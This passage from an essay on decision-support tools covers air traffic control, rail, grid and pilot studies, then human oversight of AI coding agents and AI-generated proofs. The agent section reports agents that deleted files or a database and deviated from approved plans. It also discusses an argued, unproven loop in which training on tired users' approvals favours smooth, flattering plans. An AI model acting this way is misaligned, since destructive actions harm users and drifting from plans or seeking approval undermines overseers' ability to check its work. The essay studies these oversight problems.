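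The case for caution also tends to assume that the operator's own plan will be good. Suppose a fraction q of the tool's proposals are poor, and a fraction r of the plans she would make herself. Let S be the time she needs to make her own plan and L the time she loses to a poor one. If she cannot tell good proposals from poor ones, accepting a proposal costs her qL on average, and rejecting it costs S + rL. She should accept it when:

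q < r + S/L

For the dispatcher, S/L is 4/60, or about 6.7%. If her own plans are never poor, she should not accept unchecked proposals from a tool that is wrong 10% of the time. But if 5% of her own plans are poor, the limit rises to 11.7%, and she would lose 600 minutes by accepting all 100 proposals, compared with 700 by rejecting them all.

When a mistake could cause a collision, L is so large that the time saved hardly matters. The choice then depends almost entirely on whether the tool's rate of serious mistakes, q, is lower than the operator's, r. If it is, refusing the tool's proposals makes the system less safe, even if refusing feels responsible. Operators may misjudge which rate is lower, as Balfe's signallers seem to have done when they compared themselves with automatic route setting. Both rates are also hard to measure when serious mistakes are rare.

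Refusing proposals can also limit how much traffic a system can handle. Suppose a controller resolves 15 conflicts an hour and spends 40 seconds on each, which takes 10 minutes. If the number of aircraft doubles, the number of pairs that could conflict roughly quadruples, so she might have 60 conflicts an hour. Solving them all herself would take 40 minutes, leaving her 20 minutes for everything else. If she could check each proposal in 10 seconds, accept three out of four and solve the rest herself, the conflicts would take 20 minutes.

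A control centre whose controllers refuse most proposals would have to admit fewer aircraft, which would delay airlines and passengers. But a centre that admits twice as many aircraft because its controllers usually accept the proposals leaves them much less time to refuse one. If the tool then begins to make poor proposals, the controllers will need to check them more carefully, but the heavier traffic will leave them little time to do so.

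## Can a tool help while the operator still makes the plan?

The tools discussed so far produce a complete plan and leave the operator to judge it. Software can also help her earlier, by showing which actions are safe, checking a plan she has drafted or working out its details. A few control rooms already use such tools.

### Woods's case against finished answers

In the 1985 paper *Cognitive Technologies*, Woods criticised the expert systems that companies were then building as consultants for doctors and engineers. The user typically typed in the required data, received a solution, perhaps with a justification, and then accepted or overrode it. Woods, who worked at the engineering company Westinghouse, objected that this used the person as an interface between the machine and the world. The user had to gather data and filter out bad answers, and researchers knew very little about how well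 people could do the filtering.

When users rejected a tool's answers, designers tended to blame the users' attitude rather than the tool. Woods quotes a suggestion that doctors should be able to enter the facts they thought important, even if the program did not use them.

Woods also described a double bind that resembles the complaint of today's controllers' associations. The user is responsible for the result and may overrule the machine, but in practice can only accept or reject what it offers. By contrast, people who refer a problem to a human specialist usually hand over both the authority and the responsibility. Woods expected some users to reject everything and others to stop exercising judgement because the consequences of wrongly overruling the computer would be too serious for them.

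One of his examples comes from circuit design. A program lays out a chip but leaves five wires for the engineer to connect. The engineer doesn't know why the program put everything else where it did, so he has to rethink the whole problem.

Woods based his alternative on studies of how specialists advised computer users at a university. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser asked for some facts, thought about them and announced a solution, often to a slightly different problem from the one the user had. In the better sessions, the adviser and the user worked out together what the problem was. Woods concluded that a good tool should help people answer questions such as "What would happen if I did this?" He saw two ways to build one, as a program that criticises the user's plan or as a graphic display that shows her the problem's structure.

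The paper makes an argument and reports no experiment of its own. It assumes that the person and the machine each have knowledge the other lacks. This assumption is less certain now that software is much more capable, but it still holds when a signaller knows about a broken-down train that is missing from the tool's data.

### Displays that mark the safe choices

A solution space display marks which actions are safe and leaves the operator to choose one. In the version for air traffic control developed at Delft University of Technology, the controller clicks on an aircraft and a ring appears around it. The direction of a point from the centre gives a heading, and its distance from the centre gives a speed. The inner and outer edges of the ring mark the slowest and fastest speeds the aircraft can fly. Software colours every combination of heading and speed that would bring the aircraft within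 5 nautical miles of another. The controller drags the aircraft's speed arrow into a clear area and confirms the instruction.

In the crossing example, the two aircraft start about 56.6 nautical miles apart. The software could work out the coloured area for the eastbound aircraft like this:

1. It draws a circle with a radius of 5 nautical miles around the northbound aircraft.
2. It finds every relative motion, meaning the eastbound aircraft's motion as seen from the northbound one, that would enter this circle. These motions form a wedge about 5 degrees wide on each side of the direct line between the aircraft.
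3. It adds the northbound aircraft's own velocity to every point in the wedge, which turns relative motions into actual headings and speeds.

Because both aircraft fly at 480 knots, the closest approach after the eastbound one turns by an angle φ is 56.6 × sin(φ/2) nautical miles. This distance is 5 nautical miles when φ is about 10 degrees. The display therefore colours headings from about 80 to 100 degrees at the current speed, and the controller's planned heading of 110 degrees is outside that range. She can also see that changing speed alone is impractical, because the aircraft would have to slow to about 402 knots or accelerate to about 574.

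A third aircraft would add its own wedge. If it blocked headings from 105 to 125 degrees, the controller would see at once that her usual turn no longer worked but a left turn would. If the pilot then refused the left turn because of a storm, the controller would still see the other options.

These displays were developed partly because controllers disliked finished solutions. *Solution Space Concept* (Klomp, Riegman and colleagues, 2019) describes a European research programme of the late 1990s that set out to solve conflicts automatically. The researchers dropped the idea early because controllers opposed it, and built the Highly Interactive Problem Solver instead. This display marked the parts of an aircraft's route where a conflict could occur and updated them whenever the controller changed the route. The marked zones did not always match the controllers' view of how serious a problem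 was, and they sometimes contradicted the separate conflict warnings, which made controllers distrust the tool.

The design by Klomp and colleagues also accounts for arrival times. Suppose an aircraft has 100 nautical miles to fly to its exit point at 450 knots and can go no faster than 480. By speeding up, it can fly about 106.7 nautical miles and still arrive on time. The turning points that use all of this extra distance lie on an ellipse, and a turning point halfway along the route can be up to 18.6 nautical miles to the side of the direct path. The display shades the inside of the ellipse and marks the parts where a turning point would cause a conflict.

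### Do these displays help controllers?

The experiments are small and their results are mixed. In *Solution Space Decision Support for Reducing Controller Workload in Route Merging Task* (2021), Mercado Velasco, Borst and colleagues asked 12 people with different levels of expertise to merge streams of traffic. With the diagram, they found solutions faster, gave significantly fewer commands and reported less workload, and aircraft separation did not get worse. The professional controllers among them changed their methods in the same way as the others but used the diagram more cautiously.

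An earlier test went worse for professionals. Borst, Westin and Hilburn (2012), in *An Investigation into the Use of Novel Conflict Detection and Resolution Automation*, gave a simplified diagram to three retired controllers and to two students who already knew the diagram. The controllers let aircraft come too close in half the scenarios, while the students never did. The controllers were sceptical about the diagram's accuracy and usefulness, and probably relied on their own judgement instead. But they had a lower-resolution screen, which made distances harder to judge, and the simulator ran at four times normal speed. Five people are too few to separate these explanations.

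Learning with the display does not seem to make people much better or worse at working without it. *Ecological Approach to Train Air Traffic Control* describes an experiment in which 16 students trained with either such a display or ordinary instruction. The two groups later performed about equally well on a conventional radar screen. With so few students, the experiment could have missed a real difference, and the students had no established skill to lose.

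Controllers at Maastricht have used LORD, a tool based on this research, since March 2024, according to TU Delft (2024). LORD shows controllers which actions are safe, which goes beyond the conflict detection that EUROCONTROL's factsheet describes. The centre handles up to 5,500 flights a day, so controllers evidently find the display practical. TU Delft says the tool makes decisions faster and more intuitive, but its announcement is weak evidence of that because the university helped create the tool.

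A display that divides actions into safe and unsafe can also encourage fragile choices. In the crossing example, a turn of 11 degrees is just outside the coloured area and leaves about 5.4 nautical miles between the aircraft. It looks as safe as a turn of 20 degrees, but a small change in the wind could make it unsafe. Klomp, Borst and Mulder (2014), in *Ecological interface design*, were concerned that such a display might make it harder to cope with changes like this. They developed a measure of how well a solution withstands disturbances, and a future display could show that measure.

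The display also depends on accurate positions. If the software receives a late position report for one aircraft, it colours the wrong headings and may leave an unsafe one uncoloured. The controller can catch this only by comparing the coloured areas with the aircraft on her radar.

### Turning the display into a planner

Displays like these work best for simple changes, such as one new heading or one extra turning point. *Solution space path planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) uses the same idea to find longer routes. Its program covers the airspace with a grid of points 2.5 nautical miles apart and works out which points an aircraft can reach without a conflict, a turn of more than 60 degrees or too much delay. It then continues from the point with the shortest total time, which is the time flown so far plus the time for a straight flight to the exit, and repeats these steps until it reaches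 the exit.

Zou and colleagues aimed for a computing time under 100 milliseconds, so that a controller could try one idea after another without waiting. They tested several versions on simulated traffic with 20 aircraft at the same height. The fastest took an average of 3.2 milliseconds per aircraft on a laptop and found a conflict-free path for 98.95% of the aircraft. When they allowed only one turning point instead of five, that share fell to 91.25%.

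The simulations assumed constant speeds and exact knowledge of where every other aircraft would go. No controllers took part, so the simulations don't show whether controllers would understand the routes. The program can display the points it searched and the zones it avoided, which would let a controller trace how it reached its answer, though following a search through dozens of points might take a long time.

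Whether the planner avoids the problems of a proposal tool depends on how designers use it. If the controller places the first turning point and the program completes the route, she has chosen the main idea and can quickly try another. But if the program displays a complete route before she has thought about the conflict, she is back to checking a plan she did not make.

### Critics that check the operator's plan

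A critic is a program that looks for faults in a plan the operator has made. In the crossing example, the controller would enter her planned turn for the eastbound aircraft before giving the instruction. The critic would compare the new track with the other traffic and warn her if it led towards an aircraft she had overlooked. If it found nothing wrong, she would give the instruction as planned.

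In the 1990s, Stephanie Guerlain, Philip Smith and colleagues built a critic for blood banks, where technologists identify the antibodies in a patient's blood before a transfusion. The technologists recorded their conclusions on the screen as they worked, and the program warned them when it detected a likely error. In an experiment, technologists with the critic made fewer wrong identifications than those without it. The result is encouraging because the participants were professionals doing a realistic task. But each blood sample has a correct answer, and laboratories have established procedures for finding it. A critic for air traffic control could detect a loss of separation similarly, but judging whether a safe turn was a poor choice would be harder.

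Language models can criticise plans that people describe in their own words. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (Zhang and Reicherts, 2025) discusses an experiment in which people invested in funds on behalf of a client. One tool recommended a set of funds. The other asked people to describe their own plan and reasons, then commented on things they might have overlooked. With the second tool, people made fewer trades and built slightly better diversified portfolios. They also seemed to feel more responsible for their decisions, whereas people using the first tool tended to blame it for disappointing results.

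Participants were evenly divided over which tool they preferred. The tool that recommended funds gave them more new ideas because it did not start from their own plan. Some people found it hard work to write out their reasons, and some who had already settled on a plan struggled to use comments that contradicted it. A tool that critiques plans may therefore improve a reasonable plan without leading anyone to a completely different and better one.

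False alarms are also a problem because most of an expert's plans are sound. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 plans contain a serious fault. A critic that finds 90% of the faults and wrongly objects to 10% of the sound plans would give 18 correct warnings and 98 false ones. Only about 16% of its warnings would be right, and operators might begin to ignore them. Woods cited work showing that a warning system's evidence quickly loses value if the system leans towards or against raising alarms, even if it is good at telling real problems from normal conditions.

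### Editing a plan that the machine carries out

Arne Andersson, Bengt Sandblad and colleagues at Uppsala University worked with Sweden's national rail authority to try another division of work, called control by replanning. The dispatcher edits a plan of the coming traffic, and an automatic system sets the trains' routes when the time comes.

The plan is a graph with distance on one axis and time on the other, so each train appears as a sloping line. If a northbound train on a single-track railway falls ten minutes behind, its line may cross a southbound train's line between two stations, where the trains cannot pass each other. The dispatcher changes the southbound train's line so that the train waits at the last station before that point. The lines then meet at the station, and the automatic system later sets the routes to match.

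In the Swedish approach, the dispatcher decides which train goes first and the machine carries out the plan. She can see on the graph what will happen in half an hour. This deals with British signallers' most common complaint about automatic route setting, that they could not tell what it would do next. The dispatcher also keeps practising planning, although she no longer sets each route by hand.

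However, the dispatcher must keep the plan up to date. If a train breaks down while she is dealing with another problem, the machine will follow the old plan until she changes it. The interlocking still prevents unsafe routes, so the likely result is delay. A large disruption may also require changes to dozens of trains, and the graph shows the conflicts but not the best way to remove them.

Swedish dispatchers have used the approach in a working control centre, which shows that it is practical. Showing that they make better decisions with it than with a proposal tool would take a direct comparison.

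Controllers could use a similar graph for aircraft. In the display by Klomp and colleagues, a steeper line means a slower aircraft, and coloured areas mark where another aircraft would be too close. The controller can see whether changing the aircraft's speed would move the line clear of those areas.

### Several plans with the evidence for each

GridOptions comes closer to proposing a solution, but it gives engineers several to choose from. TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid and part of the German one, uses it in a control room. When the tool forecasts that a line will be overloaded within 24 hours, it suggests ways to connect the lines differently at substations so that some of the power takes another path. Even simple changes of this kind could reduce the load on congested lines by 10–20%, according to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control (2025)*.

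Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* that the tool searches for plans that balance grid security against the plan's complexity. It also looks for plans that differ in kind, because otherwise an engineer might receive five versions of the same idea. She sees the advantages and disadvantages of each plan side by side, makes the decision and carries it out herself.

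A wider choice takes longer to check, so an engineer who needs two minutes to understand each plan would need ten minutes for five. This delay matters little when the overload is expected tomorrow, but it would rule out the approach for many urgent problems. The list can also leave out the best kind of plan. In the Weasel experiment, some military planners left out something that was missing from the program's list, and a grid engineer could do the same.

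Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest letting engineers enter their own plan and compare it with the tool's. In the crossing example, this would be like showing the controller's turn and the tool's side by side, with the predicted distances for both. The feature did not exist when they wrote in 2025, but they listed it as a possible improvement, along with alerts when the tool suggests an action it has never suggested before.

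They also argue that giving evidence for and against several options reduces both excessive trust and excessive distrust. That is plausible, but they give no measurements of how TenneT's engineers decide with and without GridOptions. They say the tool still needs measures of uncertainty and reliability.

### Pilots choosing where to land

The most direct comparison between recommendations and earlier help comes from aviation. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) asked 32 professional pilots from four German airlines to choose another airport after an emergency. The pilots had a median of 2,500 flying hours. Each sat alone in a flight simulator with one of four versions of a tool on a tablet. All four versions showed a table of nearby airports with their runways, weather, flying time and fuel left on arrival.

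Two versions showed the table throughout the flight, with possible problems highlighted in yellow and red, so that pilots could prepare before anything went wrong. Zhang and colleagues call this continuous support. The other two showed the table only after the emergency began.

Each pilot faced an engine failure after leaving Geneva, a passenger's heart attack over the Atlantic and the sudden closure of Hamburg airport. In the last case, the tool recommended nearby Hanover, which looked sensible. It did not take into account that other flights to Hamburg would also be diverting there and that Hanover was running out of room. The researchers had told the pilots that the tool considered only what was in the table.

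| Version | Before the emergency | After the emergency | Chose Hanover without considering the traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain table | Nothing | Table only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | Nothing | Table with up to three recommended airports | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | Table with highlights | Table with highlights for that emergency | 4 of 8 |
| Both | Table with highlights | Table with up to three recommended airports | 3 of 8 |

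Only the difference between recommendations and the plain table was statistically significant. If recommendations and continuous support misled pilots equally often, chance alone would produce a gap of at least six to four in this direction about 30% of the time. Zhang and Reicherts later wrote that continuous support led to less overreliance than recommendations, but these results are too weak to support so firm a claim.

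Highlights can mislead people too. The tool marked slightly wet runways at Berlin and some other airports in red, although pilots considered them safe. Pilots with the plain table dismissed the wet runways briefly or did not mention them. Pilots who saw the red found it hard to ignore, and one said it was part of why he had looked at Hanover. A display's colours can therefore influence a decision even when it makes no recommendation.

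Pilots decided no faster with recommendations than with continuous support. In the engine failure, they were faster with all three versions that had AI help than with the plain table, by an average of 85 seconds with recommendations, 99 with continuous support and 119 with both. The differences among the three were not significant. In the medical emergency, pilots with both kinds of help decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, but this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.073). In the Hamburg case, where nobody was in a hurry, pilots took about equally long with each version.

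The pilots' spoken thoughts suggest why the combination was quick in the medical emergency. Many had already chosen Casablanca in case something urgent happened, so when the tool recommended it too, they took this as confirmation. Pilots who saw only the recommendation had to check it first. Preparation helped less in the other emergencies. Pilots spent several minutes dealing with the failed engine while the aircraft flew on. When Hamburg closed, those who had prepared for an urgent landing had little use for that plan.

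The two versions with continuous support also gave pilots the table earlier, which weakens the comparison. A plain table available throughout the flight might have helped just as much. The researchers also started timing only when pilots called up the tool or switched it to emergency mode, so they did not count the earlier preparation. That is reasonable for emergencies, when seconds matter most, but the tool may have moved some of the work to a quieter time rather than removed it.

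Thirty of the 32 pilots said the greatest benefit was a quick overview of information they would otherwise have to collect from several places. Seventeen found the tool's recommendations helpful or asked for them, while eleven rejected them or did not find them useful. The pilots most often asked what the tool's figures included, such as whether the flying time covered the approach to the runway, and few asked how it calculated its advice.

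### Delegating the details

An operator can also set the goals and limits and let software work out the rest. A controller might ask for a route with no more than one turn, a delay under five minutes and at least 7 nautical miles of separation from other traffic. She then checks whether the route meets her conditions, which is easier than guessing what the tool was optimizing for.

In the diversion study, pilots who received recommendations could do this in a small way. They could change the tool's criteria, such as the minimum fuel on arrival, and watch the ranking change. Some used this to find out why the tool had not recommended the airport they preferred. One pilot could not get the tool to recommend his preferred airport however he changed the criteria, which made him reconsider his choice.

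Pilots disagreed about which decisions to hand over to the tool. One wanted it to handle only hard facts such as wind and fuel, and to leave the airline's preferences and the crew's knowledge of an airport to people. Another wanted it to judge when an emergency was serious enough to justify breaking a normal limit.

Settings can have consequences the operator does not expect. In Zou and colleagues' simulations with 20 aircraft, giving much more weight to separation in one version of the planner raised the average distance between aircraft only from 39.2 to 41.1 nautical miles, while the average delay rose from about 13 seconds to 74. When they limited turns to 30 degrees instead of 60, the fastest version found conflict-free paths for 92.7% of aircraft, down from about 99%. A controller who changed these settings would need to see such effects before relying on the result.

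An operator can also delegate more than a single route. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a design in which the operator combines simple automatic functions and normally does not look inside them. If one fails, the system must be able to return control to her at a more detailed level. TU Delft says its researchers are working with the Maastricht centre on software that would let a controller hand part of the traffic to a "digital colleague". She would then be out of the loop for those aircraft, and would have to catch up quickly if the software returned them during a difficult period.

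### When should a proposal appear?

MAHALO's researchers advise showing a proposal before the controller has decided what to do, because a later one has to compete with her own plan. Research on cognitive forcing, which means designing tools to make people think before they accept advice, favours the opposite order. In experiments that Zhang and colleagues summarise, tools showed their advice only after people had given their own answer, or after a delay. This reduced uncritical reliance on the advice, but people liked the tools less and had no help while forming their own answers.

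The order also affects how much time a tool can save. In the earlier illustration, a controller needs 40 seconds to solve a conflict and 20 to check a proposal, and adopts three proposals out of four. The table applies these figures to a busy hour with 60 conflicts, and adds a critic that comments on one plan in ten:

| Method | Average time per conflict | Time per hour |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 40 seconds | 40 minutes |
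| The tool's proposal first | 30 seconds | 30 minutes |
| Her own plan first, then the tool's | 60 seconds | 60 minutes |
| Her own plan first, then a critic | 42 seconds | 42 minutes |

A controller who always had to make her own plan and then study the tool's would have no time left for anything else. In practice it might take less time, because she could stop checking once she saw that the two plans matched. Even so, asking for her plan first can catch mistakes but cannot free her to handle more traffic. A critic takes up much less of her time because it usually has nothing to report.

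An early proposal saves time but may limit what the operator considers, as seems to have happened with some of the pilots who rerouted flights around storms. If the proposal comes late, she can form her own judgement first, but she may have stopped looking for alternatives by then. Zhang and Reicherts suggest offering it in between, when a person has a rough idea and is still weighing it up. Software cannot observe this stage directly, but it could wait until the controller selects an aircraft or starts to move its route.

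Several pilots in the diversion study wanted to see a recommendation only after reaching their own decision. One compared this to the good practice of a captain asking for the first officer's view before giving his own, because a junior colleague might otherwise just agree.

Whether the operator should make a plan before seeing the tool's proposal probably depends on how much time she has. A controller with 25 seconds left to act cannot take 40 to make her own plan, so a tool that showed its proposal only after she finished would be useless. A grid engineer dealing with an overload expected tomorrow has time to draft a plan first.

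## Does the concern carry over to AI agents that write code and proofs?

Software developers often have at least as much time to decide as that grid engineer. Many now hand part of their work to coding agents, AI programs that take a goal, plan the changes, edit the files and test the result. Suppose a developer asks an agent to update an airline's website so that customers can change their flight dates. Half an hour later, the agent has edited twelve files and reports that everything works. Like a controller when a tool proposes a turn, the developer has a complete solution she did not make, which she can accept, change or reject.

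### How supervising an agent differs from a control room

In some ways the developer has an easier job than the controller. She asked for the work, so she seldom has a finished plan of her own that conflicts with it. She can run the new code on a copy of the website and see whether the date changes. If a fault turns up next week, she can restore the old version. She can also spend an hour on a change she doesn't understand, whereas a controller may have 25 seconds.

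The developer cannot undo everything an agent does, though. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) mentions agents that deleted files and one that erased a database. Restoring the old code does not bring back lost customer records. Agents therefore often ask for permission before they act, and for a few of those requests the developer is nearly in the controller's position.

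Her main difficulty is the amount she has to check. The research group Epoch AI looked at accepted changes to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had three AI models estimate how long an experienced developer would need to reproduce each one without AI. By their estimates, on a small but growing share of the days people contributed, one person's changes would have taken more than 24 hours to reproduce. In July, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, put the average increase in code output among contributors at Anthropic at eightfold. A team that used to spend an hour a day reading new code would need a whole working day to read eight times as much at the same pace.

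### The argument that supervision wears people down

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents damages the abilities that supervision requires.

Part of the damage happens within a working session. An agent repeatedly asks whether it may run a command or edit a file. Nearly all the requests are harmless, so the user stops reading them closely, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. She may then approve a harmful request, such as one to delete the wrong folder.

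Other damage takes months to develop. People who leave the work to an agent get less practice at looking for evidence and weighing alternatives, and beginners may never learn to do the work they are supposed to check. Bainbridge made the same argument about process plants.

Mitchell and colleagues raise a danger that Bainbridge did not have to consider, because agents can learn from their supervisors. Companies train AI models on human feedback and often judge agents by how many of their actions users approve. A tired user may approve a plan because it reads smoothly. If the company counts this as a success, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which will make careless approvals more likely. A control-room tool that learned from the proposals controllers accepted could develop the same fault.

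This loop is a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred AI models that flattered them, which makes the loop plausible. But they argue a position without reporting an experiment of their own, and they do not show that the loop has happened with agents.

Much of their evidence for lost skill also comes from people who used AI for other work, such as writing essays, not from people who supervised agents. It therefore cannot show whether supervising itself reduces skill or whether people lose skill because they stop practising. The remedy depends on the cause. If the cause is lack of practice, a developer could supervise agents four days a week and write code by hand on the fifth. If it is exhaustion from supervising, she needs shorter sessions.

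One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that someone using a search engine only judges a page, while an agent's user has to authorise steps in a plan already under way. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. The second point is stronger. British signallers did learn the quirks of automatic route setting, but its rules hardly changed for years.

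Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better displays and explanations will solve the problem. But they point out that an explanation helps only someone alert enough to read it critically, and that no display can relieve fatigue. The fact-checking experiment by Irons and colleagues supports their caution, since people who read an AI's explanation missed more than half of the errors.

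The last objection is that well-aligned agents will not need supervision. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that training on users' approvals cannot produce them if the users have stopped checking. This is a good argument against relying on approvals, but a weaker one against the possibility that agents will make fewer serious mistakes than the people checking them. Careless approvals would then matter less.

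Their proposed remedies include having users write down their own view before seeing the agent's, rotating people between tasks, and regular work without AI. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the supervisor notices. They warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to judge performance.

Planting errors would also be a slow way to tell whether a developer has become less careful. Suppose a team plants ten errors a week, and she catches nine one week and six the next. The drop may be due to chance, because even if she always has a 75% chance of catching each error, her totals for two weeks will differ by three or more about 19% of the time. The team would need many weeks of results, and somebody would have to remove every planted error she missed.

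### What experienced developers check

Mitchell and colleagues draw on the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues for evidence about coding agents. Passi is an author of both papers, so they are not fully independent. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at the same company as the researchers, and twelve used agents every day.

These developers did much of their supervising before the agent wrote anything. They set limits on what it could do, divided the work into small tasks and drew up a plan with it. They rarely watched it work, and Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the agent finished each small task quickly. Agents now take on much longer tasks, so developers may have more reason to watch than they did in 2025.

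When the developers reviewed the finished code, they relied heavily on the plan, treating it as what Dhanorkar and colleagues call a "faithful proxy" for what the agent had done. In the airline example, the plan might include a check for a free seat on the new date. The developer approves the plan, sees the agent report that it followed the plan, and doesn't read the code. But the agent may have written code that checks for a seat only when the customer starts the change, so someone else could take the seat before she pays.

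*Waypoint* (2026) cites a study by Liu and colleagues of 16,991 runs by coding agents, which found that the agents often deviated from the plans they were given. Good plans helped them solve problems, but poor plans were worse than none. Careful planning is therefore worthwhile, but an approved plan is weak evidence of what is in the code. An air traffic controller has less of this problem because she tells the pilot to make the turn she approved and can watch the aircraft make it.

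Many of the developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was right. Tests are quick to check, but they cover only the cases someone thought of. If the agent misunderstood the task and also wrote the tests, the code can pass them all and still do the wrong thing. One developer argued that people should take full responsibility for the tests and could then ignore the code.

The developers trusted AI agents most in the areas they knew least about. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". This resembles the case of the pilots who chose the right route without looking at the wind. In both cases, a good result did not show that anyone could have caught a bad one.

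Several developers said they felt distant from code they had not written. One spent "quite a bit of time" working out where to make a very small change, such as to a font size. Another compared reading an agent's code to reading someone else's handwriting. The developers also had to review the code again after each correction, because the agent might have changed other parts of it. These difficulties arise later when a user has never fully understood the plan.

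A colleague's code is also unfamiliar, however, so the developers may have been describing what it is like to read anyone else's work. The interviews did not compare AI-generated code with colleagues' code or test how well people understood the code. Developers' own impressions are not reliable either. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) cites earlier research in which developers had trouble telling correct AI-generated work from incorrect work but remained confident in their judgement. Waypoint cites work suggesting that agents that work more independently can produce more correct results but may leave developers with a weaker understanding of the changes.

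Other studies are more reassuring. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) draws on 13 observed work sessions and a survey of 99 experienced developers. The developers gave agents only a few tasks at a time and kept complex work and the most important parts of the program for themselves, although they did not always read the code. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), developers put most of their supervision into the plan so that they would have less to do later. Some asked several agents to criticise a plan and used the agents' disagreements to find its weak points.

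In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), the most recent survey, 203 developers described how they supervise agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The survey did not establish why. Approval fatigue could explain it, but developers could also have reasonably decided that some requests, such as listing the files in a folder, need no scrutiny. A better test would be to follow developers through a working day and see whether they spent less time on each request and missed more of the risky ones as the day went on.

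When these developers did step in, they were mostly correcting a misunderstood task rather than stopping a dangerous action. An agent that first confirmed what the developer wanted might therefore take less of her attention than one that asked permission at every step.

### How much time agents save

In early 2025, METR ran the best-known experiment on how AI tools affect the time developers take. It randomly assigned experienced developers' own tasks to be done with or without AI tools, and the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Those tools were far weaker than today's, so the result is now mostly of historical interest. It still shows that a tool that writes code quickly can slow developers down overall, once the time they spend prompting it and checking and repairing its work is included.

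METR began a second experiment that August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR's February 2026 update gives the results of both:

| Experiment and group | Average time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

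METR considers the later figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of the participants held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 without it, which excluded the tasks where AI saves the most time. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken.

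The developers' reluctance does not show that they had lost skill, since people may prefer to use a tool for work they can still do without it. But it makes a loss of skill harder to detect. A control centre would face the same problem if it had no baseline from before its proposal tool arrived.

Newer measurements suggest larger savings but are less rigorous. In METR's May 2026 survey, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and said it had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. They also estimated that AI had already raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, around the time METR's experiment found that developers worked more slowly with AI. This comparison is a reason to be careful with self-reports, although the survey and the experiment measured different things and don't strictly contradict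 each other.

A February 2026 METR note instead estimated savings from the records of seven staff members' work with a coding agent. These figures are probably too high, because the records leave out everything people did without AI.

Code output is also a poor measure of time saved. In the simplest version of METR's model, researchers divide their time between coding and other work as they did before. If they spend a fraction β of their time on coding and produce eight times as much code, their overall output rises by a factor of 8^β. Someone who spends half her time coding would get about 2.8 times as much done.

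These measurements show whether agents save developers time overall, but none of them separates the time spent understanding an agent's work from the time spent on everything else. They therefore cannot provide the value for comprehension used in the earlier formula. A developer can also save time by reading less, and a fault she misses may take up hours of her time after the experiment has ended.

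### Proofs that are correct before anyone understands them

In mathematics, software can establish that a result is correct even when people don't understand why. A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, explains that once the statement of a theorem is right, in principle only the existence of its proof matters, not its contents. People can therefore know that the theorem is true without following an AI's reasoning.

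On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model, about 45% of them with Lean code. Only ten of the proofs came with a summary of how the model had approached the problem, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major results produced by AI.

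Someone still has to check that the Lean code states the right theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A two-line version in Lean looks right but is false because it allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, though it would reject any attempted proof.

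Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code that Xena counted, about 38 had code that did not even state the paper's main result. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily have assumed that the code covered the whole paper.

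An expert can usually check a theorem's statement quickly, but not always. In an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, about 5,600 lines of code define what the theorem says. Understanding those lines takes much less work than understanding the whole proof, but still a substantial amount.

The proof checker can also have faults. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that people found several bugs in Lean and other checkers in 2026. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared that November, mathematicians and programmers ran it through a new checker that Breitner had built and formally verified.

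The Jacobian conjecture shows how much work can remain after a result is known to be correct. It concerns maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks space around each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first.

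In July 2026, the AI model Claude Fable helped find a map in three dimensions that disproves the Jacobian conjecture. The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0). It therefore has no inverse, since an inverse would have to send that one point back to all three. Anyone can check this with a short calculation. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) gives a computer-checked version dated 20 July, the day the counterexample was announced.

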